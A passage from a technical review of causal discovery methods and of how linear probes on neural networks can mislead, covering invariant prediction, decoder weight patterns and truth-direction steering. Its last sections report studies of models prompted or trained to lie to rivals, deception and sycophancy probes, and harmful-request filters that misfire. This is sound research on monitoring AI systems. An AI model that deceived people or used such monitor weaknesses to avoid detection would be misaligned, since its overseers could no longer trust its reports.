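Normal variables with a linear relation are the main exception. The error around the backward line is then independent of Y, because a least-squares residual is always uncorrelated with its predictor, and jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are independent. The test in the third step therefore finds no dependence in either direction. LiNGAM fails for the same reason. In the last section's example, where Y = X + U and both X and U have variance 1, X and Y − X are independent sources, but so are Y and X − 0.5 × Y, and the data fit both pairs equally well.

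Peters and Bühlmann proved in 2014 that the direction is identifiable under the further assumption that all the noise terms have the same variance, counting the cause's own variation as noise. In the example, the forward model has variances of 1 and 1, whereas the backward model has 2 and 0.5, so only the forward model satisfies the assumption. But whether the assumption holds depends on the units. If a change of units doubles every value of Y, the forward variances become 1 and 4, and neither model satisfies it.

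The whole procedure also assumes additivity. In the uniform example, a supporter of the backward model could define the noise E as the rank of X among cases with the same Y, scaled to run from 0 to 1. E is then independent of Y, and the backward model fits perfectly, with X = 10 × E when Y is 5 and X = 9 + E when Y is 14. The residual test rules this model out only because the effect of the noise on X varies with Y. Mooij and colleagues give a general construction of this kind, which works for almost any pair of variables. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in *Elements of Causal Inference*, make the broader point that even complete knowledge of the observational distribution usually does not determine the causal model.

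Mooij and colleagues justify choosing the direction with additive noise as a form of Occam's razor. If Y causes X, the data can still fit an additive model from X to Y, but only if the distribution of Y and the response of X happen to match in a special way. They consider such a match unlikely, though they cannot say how unlikely, and they call the principle an empirical assumption. It therefore needs testing on cases where the causal direction is known.

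### The cause-effect pairs benchmark

Mooij and colleagues collected 100 such cases from 37 data sets in fields including meteorology, biology, medicine and economics. For each pair, they used outside knowledge to argue for a true direction, such as altitude affecting temperature. They tested the methods on the 95 pairs with one-dimensional variables. They counted pairs from the same data set less because such pairs, like those using four different weights of the same abalones, aren't independent tests.

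The original method of Hoyer and colleagues chose the right direction for 63 ± 10 per cent of the weighted pairs. When the pairs were ranked by confidence, it scored 0.74 ± 0.05 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A variant with a different dependence score got 69 per cent right and scored 0.68 ± 0.06 on the ranking, but neither difference was statistically significant. On simulated data, the better methods reached 85 per cent accuracy, even though the simulations broke the assumptions with non-additive noise, measurement error and, in one scenario, a confounder.

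These results are modest, since guessing is right 50 per cent of the time. Mooij and colleagues compared 37 methods, so some would have scored well by luck. They estimated that, after correcting for this, an accuracy of 65 per cent would need about 120 independent pairs to be significant. The benchmark was equivalent to only about 37 independent pairs. They concluded that some evidence suggests the causal direction can be found from observation alone, and that collecting more pairs was more urgent than inventing more methods.

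Another family of methods in the comparison looks for a mismatch between the distribution of the supposed cause and the shape of the function relating it to the effect. Earlier work had reported accuracies of around 80 per cent for two of these methods, but they did less well on the larger benchmark. When Mooij and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of one billionth to variables whose standard deviation was 1, the accuracy of both fell to chance in one standard setting. Noise that small cannot change the causal relation, but it does break ties between rounded values, so part of the earlier success probably came from how people had recorded the numbers.

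Later work has tried to relax the restriction to additive noise. In *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2024) use models flexible enough to fit almost any data in either direction, so the best fits in the two directions tie. They then average each model's likelihood over a prior, as in the comparison of three masses with six. The prior treats the distribution of the cause and how the effect responds to the cause as independent. If translating this prior into the backward direction makes the corresponding two parts depend on each other, the forward and backward models spread their probability over data sets differently, and their average likelihoods can differ.

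Dhir and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier ones across a wide range of benchmarks, while most of the earlier ones did well mainly on data that suited their assumptions. However, the method no longer guarantees the correct direction. Some data sets are plausible under both directions, so it will sometimes be wrong even if its prior is right. It also helps little when the relation is linear, which is where a second environment is most useful.

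### Invariant causal prediction

A second environment helps test direction because a change in the cause's distribution generally alters only the backward relation, from effect to cause, as the last section's two samples showed. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, apply this to machine learning and point out that most of it predicts causes from effects. For example, a writer's intention to write a 7 causes the handwritten 7, and a classifier has to infer the intention from the ink.

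Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a procedure for finding the direct causes of a target variable among many candidates:

1. For every set of candidate predictors, including the empty set, test whether the target has the same relation to that set in every environment.
2. Keep the sets that pass.
3. Return the variables that belong to all of the sets that passed.

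"The same relation" means the same regression coefficients and the same error distribution. Peters and colleagues give two tests of this for linear models. The first fits a regression to all the environments except one and checks whether its errors on the remaining environment are larger than chance would explain. The second, which is faster, fits a single regression to all the data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals between environments.

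A small invented example shows why the last step takes only the variables that all the sets share. Exposure to a toxin causes an illness, and the severity of the illness causes a symptom:

severity = exposure + U

symptom = severity + W

All variables have mean 0, and U and W are normal with variance 1. Exposure has variance 1 in environment A and 4 in environment B. The target is severity, so there are four sets to test.

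| Predictors of severity | Environment A | Environment B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | variance 2 | variance 5 | fails |
| Exposure | slope 1, error variance 1 | slope 1, error variance 1 | passes |
| Symptom | slope 0.67, error variance 0.67 | slope 0.83, error variance 0.83 | fails |
| Exposure and symptom | slopes 0.5 and 0.5, error variance 0.5 | slopes 0.5 and 0.5, error variance 0.5 | passes |

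Exposure and symptom together pass even though the symptom is an effect. Environment B doesn't change how severity produces the symptom, so the symptom adds the same information in both environments. The procedure returns only exposure because it is the only variable in both of the sets that passed. A third environment in which W has variance 4 would eliminate the pair, because the best slopes there would be 0.8 for exposure and 0.2 for the symptom.

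The procedure can also show the remaining uncertainty about each coefficient as a range, which combines the confidence intervals from all the sets that passed. With environments A and B, the range for exposure includes values near 0.5 and near 1, and the range for the symptom includes 0.

Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with gene activity in yeast, where one environment consists of ordinary strains and the other of strains with a deleted gene. The activity of a gene called YMR321C varied more among the deletion strains, so the empty set failed the test. After they accounted for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the remaining difference between the environments was not significant. The second gene is therefore a candidate cause of the first, and the procedure would return it if every set that passed included it.

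### What the procedure guarantees

If each test wrongly rejects a stable set at most 5 per cent of the time, then with a probability of at least 95 per cent every variable that the procedure returns is a direct cause. The procedure returns only the variables common to all passing sets, so if the true set of causes passes its test, every returned variable belongs to it. The procedure can include a false cause only if the true set fails, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time. This limit holds however many other sets there are and however their tests turn out.

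Even with this guarantee, the procedure can miss some or all of the causes. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and the procedure returns nothing. The same can happen with several environments if their effects cancel out. Peters and colleagues give an example in which Y = X₂ + X₃ + noise and X₃ = −X₂ + noise. If one experiment fixes X₂ at 0 and another fixes X₃ at 0, the distribution of Y can stay unchanged. The empty set then passes, although both variables are causes. But they prove that the procedure finds all the causes in a linear model with normal noise if a separate experiment shifts each variable other than the target, and in some structures one experiment on one well-placed cause is enough.

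Peters and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets in each of 100 settings. Invariant causal prediction kept its rate of false causes at 5 per cent or below, while every competing method had a rate of 40 per cent or more in some settings. But LiNGAM recovered exactly the right set of causes most often in 54 settings, compared with 23 for invariant causal prediction. LiNGAM's success is a little surprising, since it relies on non-normal noise and all the simulated noise was normal. However, they had pooled observational and experimental data, and a mixture of normal distributions with different variances is not normal. They note that no theory justifies using LiNGAM this way.

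Testing every set soon takes too much computation, because ten candidates give 1,024 sets and thirty give over a billion. For the yeast data, with 6,170 genes, Peters and colleagues first chose ten promising candidates for each target and then tested sets of at most three.

### No environment may act on the target

Researchers must assume that whatever changed between environments did not act directly on the target, but they don't have to know what changed or which variables it affected. In the example, this assumption would fail if environment B had a new treatment that changed how severe the illness was at a given exposure. The basic method also assumes that no hidden variable affects both the target and its causes, though Peters and colleagues describe extensions for some hidden variables.

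Often a violation only reduces the procedure's power. For example, if the variance of U doubles in environment B, all four sets fail and the procedure returns nothing. Other violations can make the procedure accept a wrong set. Peters and colleagues show that, under some further conditions, it may then return an indirect cause of the target but not an effect of the target. Selection on an effect is more dangerous. In the last section's example, a researcher who took X as the target would find that Y passes and the empty set fails, and would conclude that the effect Y causes X.

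These conditions are easier to meet in a trained network than in a hospital. If the weights stay fixed and nobody picks prompts by the network's answers, the network must compute its output the same way for every source of prompts. Hidden variables are still a problem. In the invented network where signal c drives refusal, the procedure would return c if someone had recorded it, but with only h recorded, every set would fail and the procedure would return nothing.

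### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction chooses among variables that are already defined. For images or text, these would be pixels or words, and no single pixel causes a label. In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation to address this. Their method instead has a network learn a representation, a new set of numbers computed from the input. The network is trained to minimise total error, subject to the condition that the same predictor, applied to the representation, is the best possible in every training environment.

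That condition is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version, IRMv1, adds a penalty:

total = sum over environments of [ error + λ × (slope of the error)² ]

The slope measures how fast the error in that environment would change if someone multiplied all the network's outputs by a number slightly different from 1. If the predictor is already the best for that environment, rescaling cannot improve it, so the slope is zero. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

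The illness example shows how this can fail. In environments A and B, exposure alone satisfies the condition with an error variance of 1, and exposure with the symptom satisfies it with an error variance of 0.5. Invariant causal prediction keeps only exposure, which is common to both sets. Invariant risk minimisation chooses the predictor with the lower error, so it relies on the symptom. If the variance of W later rises to 4, that predictor's error variance rises from 0.5 to 1.25, which is worse than using exposure alone. Data from the training environments could not reveal this problem because the symptom's own mechanism was the same in both.

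Rosenfeld and colleagues identified more general failures in 2021. In a linear model with few environments and many unstable features, a representation can combine the unstable features so that their changes cancel out in training. It then satisfies the condition and has a lower error than the truly invariant predictor. More environments make this cancellation harder, and ruling it out in their model requires more environments than unstable features. The problem is worse with nonlinear functions, because a network can satisfy the condition almost perfectly on the training environments and still behave like an ordinary network on inputs unlike them, which are the inputs the method was meant to handle.

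### Sixteen tests of causal predictors

All of this work suggests that a predictor built on causes will generalize better to new settings. In 2024, Nastl and Hardt tested this idea in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had natural domains, such as regions or groups of people, so they could train a model on some domains and test it on others.

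Nastl and Hardt used published research and expert advice to sort the input features. A feature counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. It counted as arguably causal if an effect on the target is plausible, even if the target might also affect it, and as anti-causal if the target affects it. For predicting diabetes, education and former smoking were causal, obesity and diet were arguably causal, and high blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal. They then trained about 42,000 models, from decision trees to recent neural networks, on the different sets of features.

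Up to the margin of error, the models with all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, both in the training domains and in new ones. Models with the arguably causal features were also more accurate than those with only the strictly causal ones in all 16. In seven tasks, models with all the features lost significantly less accuracy in a new domain than models with only the causal features. The causal features led to a smaller loss in only one task, hospital mortality, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had anti-causal features.

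Eight tasks had enough training domains for invariant risk minimisation and related methods, but in all eight these methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of the six tasks for which Nastl and Hardt report its results. An older causal discovery algorithm returned causes in four of 14 tasks, and one of its supposed causes of unemployment was the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year.

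Mistakes in classifying individual features do not seem to explain the results. Nastl and Hardt removed and added features one at a time and tried 500 random subsets per task. Only one task gave clear exceptions, and it makes the results harder to explain. In that task, which was to predict whether a student would answer a question correctly, models did better in new domains without the feature that recorded which skill the question tested, although the skill obviously affects the answer.

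However, many of the causal sets were very small. The two intensive-care tasks had 7,491 features, of which five counted as causal. In seven of the 16 tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common label. The theory guarantees stability only for the complete set of direct causes. As Nastl and Hardt say, these results are therefore strong evidence against the practical advice to keep only the features that are surely causes, but much weaker evidence against the theory. They put the burden on supporters of causal methods to find real data sets where the methods work, and they mention promising results on camera-trap images of animals.

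A model with the right causal coefficients has the smallest worst-case error when the features can change by any amount, but it may not have the smallest error for the changes that actually occur. In the illness example, the predictor that uses both exposure and symptom has an error variance of (1 + var(W))/4. It predicts better than exposure alone until the variance of W reaches 3, three times its value in training. Nastl and Hardt saw the same pattern in their simulations, where causal features predicted better only after a strong shift.

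### The reply from causality researchers

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all-features models: predicting income, public health coverage and voting. They used plots that Nastl and Hardt had published to compare how much each feature's relation to the target changed between domains. Many of the features with the largest changes were ones that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal or arguably causal, such as place of birth and race for income, and age for health coverage. For many of the non-causal features, the relation hardly changed.

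Causal mechanisms should be stable, so Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels are wrong or there are hidden confounders. They think the study shows that the assumptions behind causal generalisation fail in these data, but provides little evidence about causal predictors where those assumptions hold. A model that uses every feature was bound to do well because so many stable non-causal features were available.

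They add a simulation in which the target is

y = a × x + s × (b · r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a group of other features with weights b, and the noise has variance 1. Among models trained with s = 1, the model with all the features did better when s was also 1 in the test data, and the model with x alone did better when s was −1. If b · r has variance 1 and is independent of x, the error variance when s stays at 1 is 1 for the model with all the features and 2 for the model with x alone. When s changes to −1, the error variance rises to 5 for the model with all the features and stays at 2 for the model with x alone.

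The simulation supports their case less than it appears to. The equation computes y from r, so if we read it as a causal model, r is a cause of y just as x is, and changing s changes the mechanism that produces y. The simulation shows that a model performs worse when it relies on a relation that reverses, which nobody disputes, but it doesn't show that the relations that reverse tend to be non-causal.

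The re-examination of the three tasks is more informative, but a large change in a feature's relation to the target does not prove that its label is wrong, because a single cause can change its relation to the target when other causes are left out. Machlanski and colleagues also object that Nastl and Hardt did not check whether features were stable before including them, but that check would have made the test of stability circular. Causal status, as well as experts could judge it, did not predict stability in these tasks, which matters to someone deciding which features to use.

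The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that non-causal relations can be stable across the domains at hand, that real data rarely include all the causes, and that causal predictors help only when the shift is large. So good performance in a new domain is weak evidence that a model relies on causes. A model that uses symptoms can also perform well there if the symptoms' relation to the outcome stays the same.

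### Using what an intervention makes independent

Most of these studies use whatever differences between environments they can find. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, consider the case where researchers have some data from a known intervention. Suppose A causes B, and a network has to recognise both from the same input. For instance, pneumonia can cause fluid to collect around the lungs, and a network reading chest X-rays may use the fluid as a sign of pneumonia. If an intervention sets B regardless of A, the two become independent, so the network's representations of them should also be independent on those examples. Ordinary training does not use this independence, and neither does invariant risk minimisation, which treats the interventional data as another environment.

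To measure the problem, Sreekumar and Boddeti generated points in a plane in the shape of a windmill. A determines which blade a point is on, and B determines how far it is from the centre. In the observational data, B always equals A. B is easier to read from the position than A, so a network can predict A from B. They trained a network on 39,600 observational points and 400 interventional points, where they had set B at random. It then predicted A with 99.97 per cent accuracy on new observational data and 58.56 per cent on interventional data. When they gave the interventional points as much total weight in training as the observational points, the accuracies were 93.24 and 68.65 per cent, respectively.

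Across many networks of different sizes, a large drop in accuracy always came with a strong dependence between the two representations on interventional data. The rank correlation between the accuracy drop and the dependence was 0.81. Some networks had dependent representations but lost little accuracy, so dependence is a warning sign that doesn't measure how much accuracy was lost.

Their training method, RepLIn, penalizes this dependence only on the interventional examples. A network could avoid the penalty by learning representations that contain nothing useful, so a second term rewards each representation for depending on its own label. The table shows the accuracy in predicting A on interventional data for different shares of interventional examples in training. "Reweighted" means they gave both kinds of data equal weight.

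| Training method | 50 per cent | 10 per cent | 5 per cent | 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9 | 62.8 | 59.5 | 60.2 |
| Ordinary, reweighted | 73.7 | 73.6 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| IRMv1 | 78.2 | 78.6 | 76.3 | 71.8 |
| RepLIn | 87.9 | 83.2 | 73.6 | 67.5 |
| RepLIn, reweighted | 88.5 | 87.9 | 86.4 | 78.4 |

Only the reweighted version of RepLIn beats every other method at every share of interventional examples in the data, though Sreekumar and Boddeti write this of RepLIn in general. Without reweighting, RepLIn falls behind IRMv1 when the share is 5 per cent or less. The reweighted version leads the best of the other methods they tried by about seven points or more when the share is 10 per cent or above, and by about four and a half points when it is 1 per cent.

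Sreekumar and Boddeti found similar results on real photographs of faces, though they had to create the causal relation by selecting photographs so that smiling influenced which gender was shown. They then broke this link in part of the data. RepLIn's relative drop in accuracy was 4 to 7 percentage points smaller than that of reweighted ordinary training. In some photographs that only the ordinary network got wrong, that network had relied on hair or a hat to decide whether the person was smiling, while the RepLIn network had relied on the area around the lips.

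RepLIn needs a lot of interventional data when there are more variables. In a test with five variables, where half of the training data were interventional, it raised the accuracy for one of the causes from 79.7 to 95.4 per cent during interventions on one of its effects. When only 10 per cent of the training data were interventional, it scored 72.2 per cent, compared with 74.0 per cent for ordinary reweighted training. RepLIn also requires researchers to know which variable they intervened on and what its direct causes are. Invariant causal prediction requires neither, but it may fail to identify any causes.

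## Why being able to read a feature does not show what it does

A probe usually predicts a cause from its effects. For example, a statement is true or false before the network processes it, and the probe infers which from the activations. Neuroscientists do the same when they use a brain recording to infer what someone was looking at. They have found that a model can do this accurately and still mislead them about where the information is, and probes on neural networks have the same problem.

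### Encoding models and decoders

In neuroimaging, an encoding model predicts the recorded signals from the experimental condition, for example how active each brain region will be when a person hears a tone. A decoder recovers the condition from the signals. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues call these "forward" and "backward" models in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). Their terms describe only the direction of computation, whereas the forward and backward models in Forster's twenty trials were rival claims about what causes what.

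A paralysed person who controls a computer through brain signals needs an accurate decoder, and it doesn't matter how the decoder weights the signals. A surgeon who has to decide where to cut needs to know which regions are involved in a function. Researchers have often tried to answer the surgeon's question by looking for large weights in a decoder. Haufe and colleagues use a recording with two channels to show why this goes wrong:

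x1 = s + n

x2 = n

Suppose channel 1 records s + n and channel 2 records only n, where s is the signal of interest, such as the response to a tone, and n is an independent disturbance, such as the heartbeat. Both have variance 1. Channel 1 alone gives a poor estimate of s because half of its variance comes from the heartbeat. Subtracting channel 2 removes the heartbeat completely, so the best decoder has weights (1, −1). The two weights are equal in magnitude, even though channel 2 contains no information about s.

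The problem is worse in another of their examples. The class averages differ only in the first channel, but the best classifier gives the second channel twice as much weight because it uses the second to cancel noise in the first. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, the second has 0.04, and the classifier that combines them reaches 0.92.

Haufe and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the channels. In the heartbeat example, x1 has variance 2, x2 has variance 1, and their covariance is 1:

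channel 1: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

channel 2: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The result, (1, 0), is the pattern, which gives the strength of the signal in each channel. The correction works because the product is the covariance between each channel and the decoder's output, and x2 does not covary with s. The correction is unnecessary only when the channels are uncorrelated, which they rarely are in brain recordings.

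The corrected pattern describes whatever signal the decoder extracted, which may not be the one the researcher meant to study. If a light flashed with every tone, the decoder might rely on the response to the light. The correction would then accurately map that response, and the researcher would mistake it for the response to the tone.

### What each model says about causes

*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) sets out which causal conclusions the two kinds of model allow. These conclusions depend on whether the experimental condition is a stimulus, which comes before the brain activity, or a response, which comes after it.

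They ask two questions about each signal. The first is whether the signal, considered alone, varies with the condition, and an encoding model answers this. The second is whether the best possible decoder would do worse without the signal if it still had all the others.

| Varies with the condition | Decoder needs it | If the condition is a stimulus | If the condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
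| Yes | Yes | An effect of the stimulus | Possibly a cause of the response |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but gives context | Not a cause, but gives context |
| No | No | Not an effect | Not a cause |

The heartbeat channel provides context that helps the decoder interpret another channel. Decoders can also miss real effects. If a tone activates region 1 and region 1 activates region 2, both regions respond to the tone, but a decoder with data from region 1 may gain nothing from adding region 2. A decoder's weights alone therefore never show whether a signal is a cause or an effect.

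An encoding model supports a firm positive conclusion only for stimuli, because experimenters can rule out a shared cause by choosing stimuli at random but cannot assign responses at random. The rules also assume that causal influences never cancel out exactly and that there are enough data to detect every dependence. "Direct" means only that no other measured signal comes in between.

Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to electrical recordings from eighteen men they had instructed either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Rhythms over the sensorimotor cortex, the visual cortex or both appeared to respond directly to the instruction. Activity in higher areas, including the anterior cingulate cortex, also varied with the instruction, but the decoder did not need this activity, so the instruction probably affected it only through other regions.

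In a neural network, a property of the prompt is like a stimulus and its answer is like a response. If researchers assign the property at random, any activation that varies with it is an effect of the property. But an activation that varies with the answer is only a possible cause of the answer, like feature h in the invented refusal networks. Probing for a property of the prompt therefore gives evidence about the property's effect on a feature, but a claim about what the feature does needs evidence about the feature's effect on the answer.

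### The best probe and the difference between averages

The heartbeat example can also describe two neurons. Let s be 1 when a statement is true and −1 when it is false, and let n be some unrelated property that affects both neurons. The average activations are (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones, so the difference between the averages is (2, 0), in the same direction as the pattern. The probe that best separates the classes has the direction (1, −1).

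Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, fits a direction that separates the classes. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove that, with unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes, this direction is the difference between the class averages multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix. Haufe and colleagues' correction undoes that multiplication. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) connects the two ideas and defines a continuous range of directions between the probe and the difference between averages. On the Waterbirds pictures, results improved steadily as the direction moved from the probe towards the difference between averages.

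The choice of direction matters when researchers add that direction to the activations to change the network's behaviour. To compare the two directions fairly, Marks and Tegmark scale each one so that adding it to the average false statement's activations gives the same output from its own probe as the average true statement does. In the example, the difference between averages adds (2, 0), which is exactly how the activations change when a false statement becomes true and n stays the same. The probe's direction adds (1, −1), which raises the first neuron by half as much and lowers the second, as if n had also fallen by 1.

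If a later layer computes x1 − x2, both additions have the same effect on it. If it uses only x1, the probe's direction has half the effect of the other. So which direction steers better depends on the rest of the network and can't be inferred from the probe's accuracy.

### Truth directions under intervention

Marks and Tegmark made this comparison on the LLaMA-2 language models, using simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." They first used activation patching to find where to intervene. They recorded the activations for a true statement about Toronto, copied them one position at a time into a run on a false statement about Chicago, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". Copying activations at the end of the statement had a strong effect, so they looked there for a truth direction.

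They then trained directions on one set of statements and tested them on another set, about the meanings of Spanish words. A score of 0 means adding or subtracting the direction changed nothing. A score of 1 means the model treated false statements as true, or true ones as false, as confidently as it treated genuine examples.

| Training text and method | 13B model, false to true | 13B model, true to false | 70B model, false to true | 70B model, true to false |
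|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities with negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities with negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

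Truth probes produced by different methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so their accuracy did not predict the large differences between them in the 13B model. The differences were much smaller in the 70B model, where logistic regression sometimes did slightly better at turning true into false. *MURANO* (2026) repeated the strongest 13B result and obtained 0.88 and 0.98, close to the original 0.85 and 0.97.

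For the last two rows of the table, Marks and Tegmark trained the directions on text that states no facts and ends in either a very likely or a fairly unlikely word. The difference of averages still had a large effect on whether the 13B model called statements true. For the Spanish statements, truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95, so this test could hardly distinguish a truth direction from a probability direction. Changing the model's answer to "is this true?" therefore doesn't show that the direction represents truth. Training on negated statements helps separate truth from probability, because true statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Japan" tend to be less probable text than false ones such as "The city of Paris is not in France."

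Later work suggests that the advantage of averages for steering is common but not universal. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared logistic regression with the difference of averages on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and for awareness of high stakes, logistic regression was better at detecting the behaviour and the difference of averages was better at producing it. For sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim, the result was reversed, which they attribute partly to the data. They also found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection, so steering at the layer where the probe is most accurate may not work best.

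### Control tasks

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the network. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For a task such as labelling each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech, the control task gives every distinct word a random label. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on both tasks and compares them:

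selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Since random labels have no linguistic meaning, a probe can do well on them only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes labelled parts of speech about as accurately as small neural network probes, but were more selective.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test indicated that it was the most selective. The control score may be high because the network's activations identify each word, which helps a probe learn any fixed list of labels, including a random one.

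Researchers still use control tasks, sometimes designing them to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control tests for this by shuffling the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

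That control works because the researchers knew which shortcut to look for. Random word labels would not reveal that a probe reads a different real property that accompanies the intended one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. That inference is unjustified if another property predicts the labels equally well, because the probe could read that property and still beat the control. To tell which property the probe reads, researchers need data in which the two properties predict different labels.

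### Truth probes where rival properties come apart

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives an example in which the original data cannot distinguish two properties. A prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. The model learns to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The true bit and the answer the model learns to give always differ on rival prompts but always match on ally prompts, so a probe trained only on ally prompts could be reading either.

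Jayabahu measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards. At the last layer of a Gemma-2-9B model that lied to rivals every time, the probe trained on ally prompts scored 0.006 on rival prompts. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the true bit. Someone who took the first probe for a truth probe might wrongly conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, but the first probe's almost perfectly reversed ranking is what one would expect if it were detecting the prescribed answer.

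A related experiment used a Llama model instructed to deceive rivals. Two probes were right on every new ally prompt, but on rival prompts one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. More ally prompts could not have distinguished the probes, just as more data from one normal distribution could not distinguish the two regression lines.

Negated statements can help show whether a probe detects truth or only whether the things named in a statement belong together. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on statements containing "not" in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Between layers 4 and 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were nearly perfect on the original kind of statement but had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated ones. This would happen if they detected whether the city and country belong together,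 regardless of the word "not". Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early layers had not yet computed whether the statement was true.

A probe that passes several such tests can still fail another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth, including facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and generalised well to the other four. But the probes scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the data sets together, including the sycophantic lies, worked on all of them. A more general truth direction therefore exists, but testing on five varied data sets was not enough to find it.

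The same kind of test matters for filters that detect harmful requests. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on a data set whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words. On that data set, the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On a second set, the lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly respond to how harmful a prompt sounds.

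### Dictionary items on unfamiliar data

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes built on sparse autoencoder items often did worse on shifted test data than ordinary logistic regression on the activations. They did so even though each item is supposed to represent a single concept, which should give a probe that uses only a few relevant items less opportunity to pick up something else. The paper covered 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B, and eight of them had shifted test data, such as translations, altered names and more difficult examples.

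One task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single dictionary item, automatically described as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones. When Kantamneni and colleagues then translated the phrase into 15 languages, the item responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. The description fit the English data but was too broad, because the item did not represent living rooms in general.

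The researchers also tested whether the probes were failing because they included irrelevant items. A language model ranked the items by how relevant their descriptions were. Removing the less relevant ones raised the AUROC by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on another, far less than the shift had lowered it. Irrelevant items were therefore only a small part of the problem, and the apparently relevant ones did not generalise either.

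Dictionary items can still help researchers notice a shortcut. In a task to tell human text from chatbot text, one item reached an AUROC of 0.82 but seemed to respond mainly to punctuation. The chatbot's texts ended more often in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues also found this pattern with logistic regression, by looking at which words and symbols activated it most.

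Both kinds of probe have trouble with new combinations of familiar concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies training data in which concept 1 occurs with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3. When a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, the concepts have to share directions. A linear probe can then work on the combinations in its training data but fail on the missing one. This failure comes from how the concepts overlap in the activations and can happen even if the training labels are correct.

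### What a lower score means

A probe can score lower on new data without having relied on the wrong property. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that, in one model, probes explained 64 per cent of the variance in each of two quantities on familiar data, but only 40 and 34 per cent after a shift. The representation might have become worse, or the new inputs might have contained less information about the quantities, in which case even a perfect probe would have scored lower.

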